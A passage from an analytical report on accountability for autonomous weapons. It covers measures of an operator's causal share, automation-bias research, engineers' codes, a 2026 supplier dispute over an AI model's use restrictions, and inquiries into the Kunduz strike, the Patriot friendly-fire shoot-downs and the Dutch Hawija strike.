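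Ramos argues against removing people from decisions to kill in close combat, though he thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. His recollection is good evidence of what a human explanation contains, but not evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines.

Commanders could prepare part of the explanation in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before deployment, commanders would work with the system in simulations and exercises, slowing down very fast decisions and speeding up very slow ones until people could follow them. They would record which actions they authorised and under what conditions. After an incident, reviewers could compare the weapon's behaviour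 with the directive.

This would make operators and commanders answerable for reasons they wrote down before knowing the outcome. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not explain emergent behaviour, which nobody specified or foresaw. The chapter also does not specify the legal requirements and limits that each directive would need.

### Measuring the operator's share

An operator may approve every attack and still contribute little to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that contribution. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is

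Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack), and *Y* is the weapon's classification of the object (target or not). *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, equal to −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the classification is known. Since the operator makes the final decision, this uncertainty can come only from the operator. The result ranges from 0, when the classification determines the outcome, to 1, when it has no effect on the outcome.

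In an invented example, a weapon examines 100 objects and classifies 20 as targets. The operator approves attacks on 18 of the 20, rejects two, and leaves the other 80 objects alone. Since 18% of the objects are attacked, the entropy is about 0.68 bits. Once the classification is known, no uncertainty remains about the 80 dismissed objects. For the 20 targets, the split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and since they make up a fifth of all objects, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.094 bits. The operator's share is 0.094 / 0.68, or about 14%, even though the operator approved every attack.

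Douer and Meyer calculate the operator's share for a range of operators and weapons. They measure how well each one tells targets from other objects by its "detection sensitivity", the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target as the detector perceives them. In their main case, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the operator and the weapon's designers agree on how good or bad each outcome is. The operator's share falls below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and almost to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The share is 40–60% when both are equally good and 60–80% when both are equally poor.

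The operator's share also depends on values. An operator who is far more reluctant than the designers to risk hitting a civilian will overrule the weapon more often. If the weapon is three times as sensitive as the operator, this difference raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The model measures a person's average causal influence over many decisions, not blame, legal liability or the quality of anyone's judgement. An operator who ignored the weapon and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who checked every classification carefully and always agreed would have a share of zero. A ministry that tried to maximise the share would therefore encourage people to disagree with the weapon even without good reason.

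An operator also cannot use a low average share of responsibility as a defence for a particular attack. Douer and Meyer describe an older model that assigns responsibility for a single event as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's action would have made the difference. In the example, a refusal would have stopped any of the 18 attacks, so *N* is zero and the operator is fully responsible, in this causal sense, for each one. Both figures are correct, but a supervisor investigating one wrongful attack should ask about that decision, while someone deciding whether human approval is a worthwhile safeguard should look at the average.

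The calculations assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the weapon is and observes features of the objects that the weapon does not use. They also ignore time, so an operator who must approve each attack has the same share as one who can only cancel it, although someone with three seconds to cancel would surely have less influence. Douer and Meyer call the model an initial step and largely leave the comparison of its predictions with real operators' behaviour to future work. The percentages are therefore less certain than the general conclusion that requiring human approval does not guarantee that the human adds much.

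### Accountability and automation bias

Operators who expect to have to justify their decisions may check the machine more carefully. Psychologists have studied this effect in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it.

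In an early experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those who relied only on the instruments responded to events at a much higher rate, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The same three psychologists then tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not.

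The result for professional pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots with experience of computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whichever group they were in.

The pilots may already have felt so accountable in their work that an experimenter's instruction added little. But comparing pilots by how accountable they felt provides weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers made the comparison afterwards and did not assign the feelings at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which pairs a student experiment with one on commercial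 pilots, also emphasises how accountable participants felt. It probably draws on the same research programme, so it adds little independent support.

The timing of the demand also matters. In a 1999 review of the psychological literature, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. The Dutch rule has an advantage here because operators know in advance that every use of force leads to a report. But they may also know what their commander wants to hear, which could undo some of the benefit.

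Later research has not settled how far these findings apply to modern systems. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites the 2000 experiment and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but considers it unclear whether findings about accountability between people carry over to people working with machines. Accountability might also make people reject good advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason that people under greater accountability examine advice more critically, so a known error rate may reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human adviser. They designed an experiment to test this in business decisions.

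The evidence supports telling operators in advance that they will have to explain how they checked the weapon's recommendation, but it does not show that the threat of an inquiry will make an experienced crew more careful. However accountable operators feel, they cannot check a recommendation if they have no second source of information or no time to consult it.

### Engineers and their codes

A pilot knows who will read the after-action report, but the engineer who wrote the targeting software usually has no equivalent reader. Pesch attributes this to engineers' position between the institutions of the market, the state and science. An employer may ask whether a drone was delivered on budget, a defence ministry whether it meets the specification, and scientific colleagues whether the method is new. None of them necessarily asks the engineer to justify how the software treats a person carrying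 a farm tool.

Engineers therefore rely on codes of conduct, which Pesch considers too weakly institutionalised to regulate the profession well. They also use design methods in place of a forum. In value-sensitive design, engineers identify the values of the people a technology affects and build them into the requirements. Constructive technology assessment brings outside groups into the discussion while the design can still change. Both can prompt useful questions for engineers, but the people asking them usually cannot impose consequences.

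Professional bodies have tried to make these expectations firmer. The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, tells members to evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly, and the society can discipline members who break the code. This comes close to accountability in the narrow sense, but an engineer can build weapons software without joining the society, and an expelled member would keep their job unless the employer objected.

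Technical standards apply to engineering work rather than to individual engineers. The engineering association IEEE published two relevant standards in 2021. Standard 7000 sets out a process for identifying ethical concerns and turning them into design requirements, and standard 7001 describes testable levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. A ministry could write standard 7001 into a contract to oblige the manufacturer to build a weapon whose behaviour investigators can reconstruct. But someone must still question the engineers after an incident about whether they met the standard, and Pesch finds that nobody has this role.

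### Why a supplier's terms of use are not accountability

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their products. In 2026 this led to a conflict between the US defence department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). After negotiations failed, the department designated the company a supply chain risk in March.

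Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's response. On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation and broader restrictions, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's own designation, which rests on a different law. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

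According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a majority of the Washington judges found that Anthropic could enforce contractual restrictions through the model's training. They considered it reasonable for the department to worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

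In Busuioc's terms, both the contract and the training are control before the event, and neither requires anyone to explain an attack afterwards. If a military unit used a permitted model to select a target and killed the wrong people, the terms of use alone would not entitle the supplier to see the logs or question the commander.

The lawsuits required the department to justify its treatment of a supplier to judges who could overturn it, but not to justify any use of a weapon. A contract could go further by entitling the supplier to incident reports and allowing it to withdraw its product if the department's explanation were inadequate. The supplier would then be an accountability forum, though one with a commercial interest in the answer and no democratic mandate. The US department would be unlikely to agree. Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, welcomed the ruling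 because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

### Where the process breaks down

The earliest weak point in professional accountability is that commanders review their own operations. In the Dutch system, a commander describes and appraises what happened, and the prosecutor and the ministry both start from that account. The commission that investigated the Hawija strike, chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, concluded in January 2025 that the detachment commander should have reported a suspicion of civilian casualties in the after-action report. A reported suspicion automatically leads to a ministry investigation, so omitting it can remove one of the main triggers for further scrutiny.

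Three outsiders then spent more than half a year, until December 2025, examining whether the commander had completed the report carefully, fully and truthfully by the rules and normal practice of the time. The minister wrote that their inquiry put the question of truthfulness in better perspective, so the Sorgdrager commission's criticism should not be treated as the final judgement of his conduct. It took a decade to examine an account that others had relied on from the start.

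Missing records make it harder to correct such an account. The Sorgdrager commission repeatedly asked for the video from the flight over Hawija on the morning after the strike. In November 2022 the ministry replied that the recording had been overwritten, but it found the video in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. The four minutes and 25 seconds of video had been in military archives in Leeuwarden and Volkel throughout the investigation. The commission also had a compilation with fragments of it, but nobody recognised them.

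Commissie Brouwer found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the video, and attributed the failure to misunderstandings, staff changes, confused terminology and poor organisation. In 2026 a government inspectorate found the ministry's internal rules for mission archives inadequate, as the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) told parliament in June. The ministry had no single definition of a mission archive and had not clearly assigned responsibility for the records. It accepted the findings, and by then had searched all its branches three times for leftover mission records, including data from weapon systems.

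Autonomous weapons would make good records more important and harder to keep. Video of the damage shows what an attack did, but an investigator would also need the weapon's sensor images, its classifications and the exact version of its software. An F-16 returns to base with its data disk, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not transmitted.

Storage is also limited, so on flights too long for the disk, F-16 pilots switch off the recording during uneventful stretches. Devitt similarly suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could condense uneventful periods so that people can follow the rest. This would help a supervisor read the log, but the software would determine what counts as an event. If it failed to detect a family entering the target area, it might condense the minutes an investigator needed. The weapon should therefore keep the full data behind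 any summary for as long as an inquiry might need it.

Even a truthful and complete report may never reach the people who can repair the weapon. The Dutch procedure sends it to the military police, the prosecutor and senior officials, but does not mention the manufacturer. The recommendations that the minister answered in February 2026 concerned intelligence, archives, support for investigators and informing parliament. That focus is understandable for Hawija, where nothing in the minister's account suggests that the aircraft or bombs malfunctioned. The same focus would not be enough for a fault in targeting software, such as the threshold that Verdiesen's imaginary drone applied to a group's average.

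Secrecy can stop the armed forces and the manufacturer from sharing information. The armed forces may be unable to give the manufacturer a classified report, and the manufacturer may refuse to show them proprietary code. A ministry could address much of this problem in the purchase contract. The contract could require the armed forces to send the technical part of each incident report to engineers with security clearance at the manufacturer, and require the manufacturer to reply by a fixed date with a correction or its reasons for not making one. The engineers would then answer to a forum that could question their reply and withhold payment if it was inadequate.

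## Administrative accountability: inspectors, auditors and boards of inquiry

A crew's supervisors can rarely question the engineers and officials who decided how a weapon would recognise its targets. Boards of inquiry, inspectors general and audit offices can sometimes do so, without having to prove that anyone committed a crime. They usually produce a report with recommendations, which they rely on others to carry out.

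### Accountability without a crime

Legal scholars who write about accountability for autonomous weapons concentrate on criminal trials. Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that these scholars have wrongly overlooked "administrative accountability", her term for the inquiries, discipline and reforms that armed forces and other parts of government can use without going to court.

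Her argument begins with a difficulty for prosecutors. For most war crimes, they must prove that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly. If an autonomous weapon attacks civilians after a series of small errors by its engineers, its commander and its operator, there may be nobody with that state of mind. Civil claims require less, but few international courts can hear them, and governments may be immune in national courts. An administrative inquiry can still go ahead, because investigators start by establishing what happened. They may find that an officer was careless and recommend a reprimand, or that everyone behaved reasonably and the training was wrong.

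Dickinson borrows six questions from the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw: who is accountable, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard, and with what consequences. Autonomous weapons make the first question hard to answer, because the machine that chose the target cannot be held accountable. The accountable party in a criminal trial is usually an individual, but in an administrative inquiry it can also be an organisation, such as the office that bought the software, and the consequence can be a reform. This flexibility is the best reason to take Dickinson's argument seriously, since a fault in an autonomous weapon may come from decisions that several offices made over many years.

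Individuals can also face serious consequences. A US commander can reprimand or reassign people, make them pay for losses they caused through negligence, or discharge them. A separate procedure, non-judicial punishment, allows demotion and loss of pay without a court-martial.

Dickinson also expects permanent procedures for investigating violations to give the government, regardless of any particular case, a group of experts who take the rules to heart and encourage their colleagues to follow them. The chapter does not measure this effect.

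Dickinson defines administrative accountability more broadly than Bovens does. He reserves the term for oversight by independent supervisors outside the organisation, whereas she also includes commanders' investigations of their own troops, which Verdiesen would call professional accountability. The table gives examples of both kinds from the four countries in her survey.

| Country | Quick internal procedure | More formal or more independent procedure |
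|---|---|---|
| Canada | Summary investigation, which commanders can order on any matter within their command | Board of inquiry of at least two officers, which the minister or a commander convenes |
| Australia | Quick assessment by a supervisor, to decide whether to go further | Board or commission of inquiry, which can compel some civilians to testify and usually sits in public |
| United Kingdom | Service inquiry by officers | Commission that a minister sets up outside the military system |
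| United States | Commander's inquiry, or an investigation by an uninvolved officer | Inspector general, or an advisory committee of experts |

Some of these procedures explicitly cover the weapon as well as the people. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013), a British service inquiry follows an incident that caused death or serious injury, and is held partly to identify changes to procedures or equipment.

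Other inquiries depend on a suspected breach of the law. The US policy that Dickinson describes required troops to report any possible, suspected or alleged violation of the law of war for which there was credible information. A malfunction that kills friendly troops may not violate that law, so it could fall outside this requirement. Dickinson suggests a defence department directive to clarify which types of incident involving autonomous weapons fall under the law of war.

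### The Kunduz hospital strike

Dickinson's main example involves a conventional weapon. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The commander of US forces in Afghanistan appointed another general to investigate.

The investigators could trace the mistake from person to person. The gunship had taken off early, before its crew received the list of sites they must not attack. Its video link failed, so senior commanders could not see the images. Troops on the ground confirmed the target though they could not see it. Officers who had both the list and the hospital's coordinates approved the strike because they did not notice that the two matched.

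The investigating general's report is dated 11 November 2015, less than six weeks after the attack. Sixteen service members, one of them a general, received administrative penalties or other discipline, including suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand. In April 2016 the secretary of defense ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training before deployment and the command systems. The investigation had concluded that some personnel broke the law of war but did not commit war crimes, and human rights organisations that wanted prosecutions objected.

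Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the process as well as the result. He would have preferred a court of inquiry that heard most evidence in public, and he wanted someone outside the chain of command to decide whether to hold courts martial. The inquiry was not independent by Bovens's standard, because a commander ordered an investigation of his own forces and then approved its report. It still led quickly to discipline and reform, though it helped that every link in the chain was a person whom the investigators could question.

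### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The closest real test of administrative accountability for an autonomous weapon comes from the use of Patriot, an American air defence system, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's radar and software detect, track and classify incoming objects. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, considers the mode suitable for that task but not for the lower atmosphere, which is full of aircraft.

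On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery interrogated the aircraft with the electronic system for identifying friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. According to Paul Scharre's analysis, cited by Dickinson, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot.

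Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without firing. Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile for its seeker to find, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

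Only the second shot clearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. It also shows how a hasty correction can fail. The standby rule left the automatic mode on, so an ordinary order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile attack often leaves too little time to ask permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The rule was still in place in 2017.

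### What the British and American inquiries found

The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado while the US Army investigated separately. They shared information, and the British board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the board's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists a series of contributory factors.

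Several of the board's findings concerned the design of the weapon and the rules for its use. The engineers had based the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement for not preventing such a mistake. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had neglected false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

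Other factors lay outside the software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes in use. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that may not have shown up in the cockpit.

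US Central Command also announced its conclusions in May 2004. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is compatible with the British findings but much less useful for preventing a repeat. The crew could follow the rules and still kill two friendly airmen because the rules were inadequate. An investigator who checks only compliance will miss that, just as they would miss a badly chosen recognition threshold.

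Official accounts also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but the difference matters for judging whether human approval was a realistic safeguard. Better training might have saved the aircraft if the crew had a minute, but if they had only ten seconds, its safety would have depended on the software being right.

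In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

A third inquiry looked at Patriot as a whole. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives independent advice to the US secretary of defense, had a task force at work from August 2003 to June 2004. Its public summary appeared in January 2005. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries had engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened their areas and none caused damage. But it identified three shortfalls:

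- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The task force said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- The different air defence systems did not share information reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

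If Patriot's software had wrongly classified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, the campaign's 41,000 flights would have produced about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. The actual record looks very good or very bad depending on the denominator. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets that US units engaged, or 18%. Testers who reported only the rate per flight would see little reason to worry.

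### Recommendations and changes

The British board made 12 recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that they were being implemented. The senior commander who reviewed the report added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. These were matters that Britain could decide for itself. For Patriot, the published recommendations were to send the full report to the American investigators and have British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. The board had found a fault in the weapon but had no power over its owner. (A minister reported the findings to Parliament, which had no such power either.)

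The Defense Science Board recommended fixing IFF, improving the exchange of information and giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, with the necessary changes to software, displays and training. Hawley also quotes its advice that crews should train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Some changes came before the board published anything. By December 2004, satellite radio was giving Patriot battalions better contact with higher headquarters, and new software was improving the classification of airborne objects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Dickinson credits the Defense Science Board's report with prompting significant reforms. That may be right, because the task force had finished its work six months before the Army's statement. But other investigators were reaching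 similar conclusions, so it is hard to attribute any particular change to a single inquiry. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), had suggested in September 2003 that problems with training and interoperability may have contributed to the friendly fire.

A larger software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, was supposed to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army tested it from the second half of 2006 to early 2007, along with a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters that could take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reported that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance.

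The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion. In its assessment for 2007, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, it reported that the update increased some operators' workload and that some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also found that Patriot worked much better with other air defence systems than it had in 2002. But the Army had only one suitable simulator and could test only one battery at a time, so its tests could hardly reproduce the loss of the F/A-18, which began with a misunderstanding between a headquarters and its batteries.

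The Defense Science Board had expected the lessons to carry over into a successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which was to absorb Patriot by about 2015. The United States later decided not to field MEADS, as DOT&E reported, so the improvements had to be made to Patriot itself.

By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that the system was not always right, added supervision of firing decisions, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when crews met unfamiliar situations. Hawley's account is partly personal, and he had a stake in showing that his advice was right. Still, the testing office's 2007 findings support his main point that the software changed faster than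 the preparation of the people who supervised it.

### Expertise and authority

Hawley's career is a fair test of Dickinson's claim that administrative procedures build useful expertise inside government. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and he argued with system and training developers against relying on the automatic mode, but "got nowhere". More than a decade later, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted in the paper everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

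The Army also had a formal programme for studying how people and equipment work together. Over the years, its evaluators saw signs of the problems that became obvious in 2003. Developers and testers dismissed many of these as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. Tests had also shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information.

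So the Army had experts, but nobody was required to respond to them. This changed for a time in 2004, when the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of the shoot-downs. After the general moved to another post in 2005, his successor extended the study. Because the work depended on the interest of particular officers, a less curious successor could have ended it.

Even then, the experts could not make officials address their findings. According to Hawley, the request to release the 2007 software for use contained the usual assurances that all was well with the system and mostly ignored the problems with people and training. A stronger procedure would have required the officials who signed the request to answer each adverse finding from the test in writing. They could still have released the software, but a later inquiry could have examined their reasons.

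The testing office does something close to this by publishing the status of its earlier recommendations. In 2007 it listed two that are particularly relevant to the shoot-downs. In 2005 it had recommended testing air defences in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and in 2006 it had recommended simulators that could model IFF. Neither was complete by the 2007 report, four years after an accident in which IFF had failed. Publication makes such delays visible but does not end them. In a later case, DOT&E reported that the Army had postponed a flight test of a newer Patriot version against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because no target was available. It also reported that the pandemic had then delayed that version's main user test to a projected date of March 2022.

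### Who supplies the evidence

An inquiry can reach independent conclusions and still depend on the armed forces for its facts. Most members of the Defense Science Board's task force came from consultancies, defence companies and research laboratories. Its government adviser came from the Army office responsible for the Patriot programme and gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting. The task force later heard from the Air Force, the Navy, the Army's inspector general, outside analysts and the manufacturers. Its criticisms were still blunt, but it first heard what had gone wrong from the people who had run the programme.

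Secrecy limits how outsiders can use the results. The task force's full report is classified, and so are the reports of the Army boards that Hawley quotes. The Army's public statement of 2004 mentions better classification software but doesn't give the criteria, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the Army corrected the fault that the British board had found. Such details could help an enemy disguise a missile as an aircraft, which is a good reason to keep them secret. A government could still let a few cleared engineers from outside the programme examine the criteria, and publish only their verdict on whether the correction worked.

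Investigators examining an enemy's weapon may have only the wreckage. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself, because it carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. A missing antenna can show that no operator was in contact with the drone, but not why it attacked those three people. To hold anyone accountable, the investigators would also need someone on the Russian side who was obliged to answer their questions.

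### Auditing the weapon before an accident

Boards of inquiry start with an accident and tend to look first at the people nearest to it. Ding (2024) examines earlier decisions in case studies that include the Patriot shoot-downs and the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that human error played a part in each case, but that the choices senior procurement officials and contractors made about software development were central to the risk. If he is right, auditing the contract and the development process may do more good than investigating the crew.

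*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. It therefore proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress would know where a system was likely to fail.

The Patriot case supports this only in part. Long after Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army changed the software, the chain of command and some of the training. But it never undid the original decision to give the system an automatic mode that leaves operators few points at which to intervene. Hawley concludes more generally that a flawed concept may be impossible to change once development has begun. Certification would have been a good time to question Patriot's concept. It would have been less useful against the later problem, which arose when the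 Army used a system with known limits in crowded airspace. To address that problem, auditors would have had to return whenever the weapon's mission changed.

Inspectors would have to return even more often if the weapon kept learning after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire points out that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one moment, and that the certification loses value as the system adapts. An enemy can also influence what the system learns by deceiving its sensors. By the time investigators arrived after an accident, the software might already classify the same object differently.

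The number of attacks may also become a problem. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran in early 2026, a pace that AI-assisted systems helped to achieve. If one strike in a hundred led to a credible report of civilian harm, that first day alone would call for ten inquiries. The inquiry into the Kunduz strike occupied a general, several assistant investigators and a staff for over a month. Inspectors could handle part of this workload by examining a random sample of strikes in depth, whether or not anyone had complained. They might also find errors that no one survived to report.

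## Political accountability: ministers, parliaments and public inquiries

Inspectors and auditors can find a fault in a weapon, but a minister usually decides whether to pay for a correction or stop using the weapon. In a parliamentary democracy, the minister answers to parliament for that decision, and members of parliament (MPs) answer to the voters. Authority passes down this chain to the armed forces. Information about what they did has to come back up, and any official along the way can delay it or leave something out.

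### How a parliament can reach a weapon

MPs can put written questions to a minister, who must answer on the record. A committee can take evidence from the minister or a senior officer, in private if the subject is secret. The whole house can debate the issue and pass a motion, a formal statement of what it wants the government to do. It can also press for regular reports or an inquiry.

None of these instruments changes a weapon by itself. If MPs passed a motion against drones that fire based on a group's average recognition score, the ministry would still have to turn the motion into a technical requirement and pay the manufacturer to meet it.

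Legislation and the budget give parliament more direct control. A parliament could approve the money for a drone only on condition that it records its sensor images and classifications, and the ministry would have to write that requirement into the contract. Such conditions work best before the purchase. Later, parliament can still withhold money for an upgrade until a problem is corrected, but few MPs will want to delay spending on a weapon that troops are relying on in a war.

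A parliament's say over missions also affects how the armed forces use their weapons. The Dutch government sets out a planned mission in an "Article 100 letter", named after an article of the constitution. Its letter of September 2014 announced that six F-16s would join the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq, and the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) broadly supported the mission. Many of the parties that later judged the Hawija strike had therefore backed the campaign it was part of.

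### What Dutch MPs learned about Hawija

The Hawija strike of June 2015 shows how news of civilian deaths reaches a parliament from a military unit, because investigators have since reconstructed most of the steps. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. Coalition planners had been studying the target, a bomb factory, since December 2014. They knew it held explosives but badly underestimated how much, and the explosion devastated buildings far outside the target area.

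The table below is based mainly on the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2019), a letter to parliament dated 25 November, and the Tweede Kamer's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2020), which contains the minister's answers to MPs' questions. The information about the commander's telephone call comes from the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a later letter in the same series. An MP recounted the statement of 23 June 2015 in a Tweede Kamer debate four years later.

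| Date | Inside the government | In the House of Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 3–15 June 2015 | The commander reports possible civilian casualties by telephone within hours. Officials brief the defence minister on 9 June. On 15 June, US Central Command judges it credible that there were civilian casualties. | MPs hear nothing from the ministry. |
| 23 June 2015 | The ministry's own inquiry continues. | The minister writes that, as far as she knows, Dutch operations have caused no civilian casualties. |
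| August 2015 | The Red Cross passes on an unconfirmed report of 170 civilian deaths in Hawija. | An MP asks about Dutch involvement. Ministers decline to discuss specific cases. |
| January–July 2016 | An American inquiry and then the ministry's own find civilian casualties probable. | The minister mentions two continuing investigations. |
| June 2017 | The public prosecutor's investigation continues. | The chief of defence briefs MPs in confidence. |
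| February–April 2018 | The prosecutor decides to take no further action. | A public report mentions four possible cases, without places, dates or numbers. |
| November 2019 | The government decides that it can now release the details. | The minister names Hawija and gives the date and the likely number of casualties. |

Those at the bottom of the chain of command passed information on quickly by telephone but reported it poorly in writing. The after-action report mentioned serious damage to buildings but no suspected civilian casualties. The three outsiders who later examined the commander's conduct found that the detachment recorded only what it or a coalition partner had observed. Of more than 500 such reports from the first Dutch deployment, only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. The three cleared the commander, and the minister accepted that he was not to blame. The prosecutor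 received the report on 29 June but saw no reason to investigate, and opened an inquiry only in March 2016, after the ministry had passed on the American findings.

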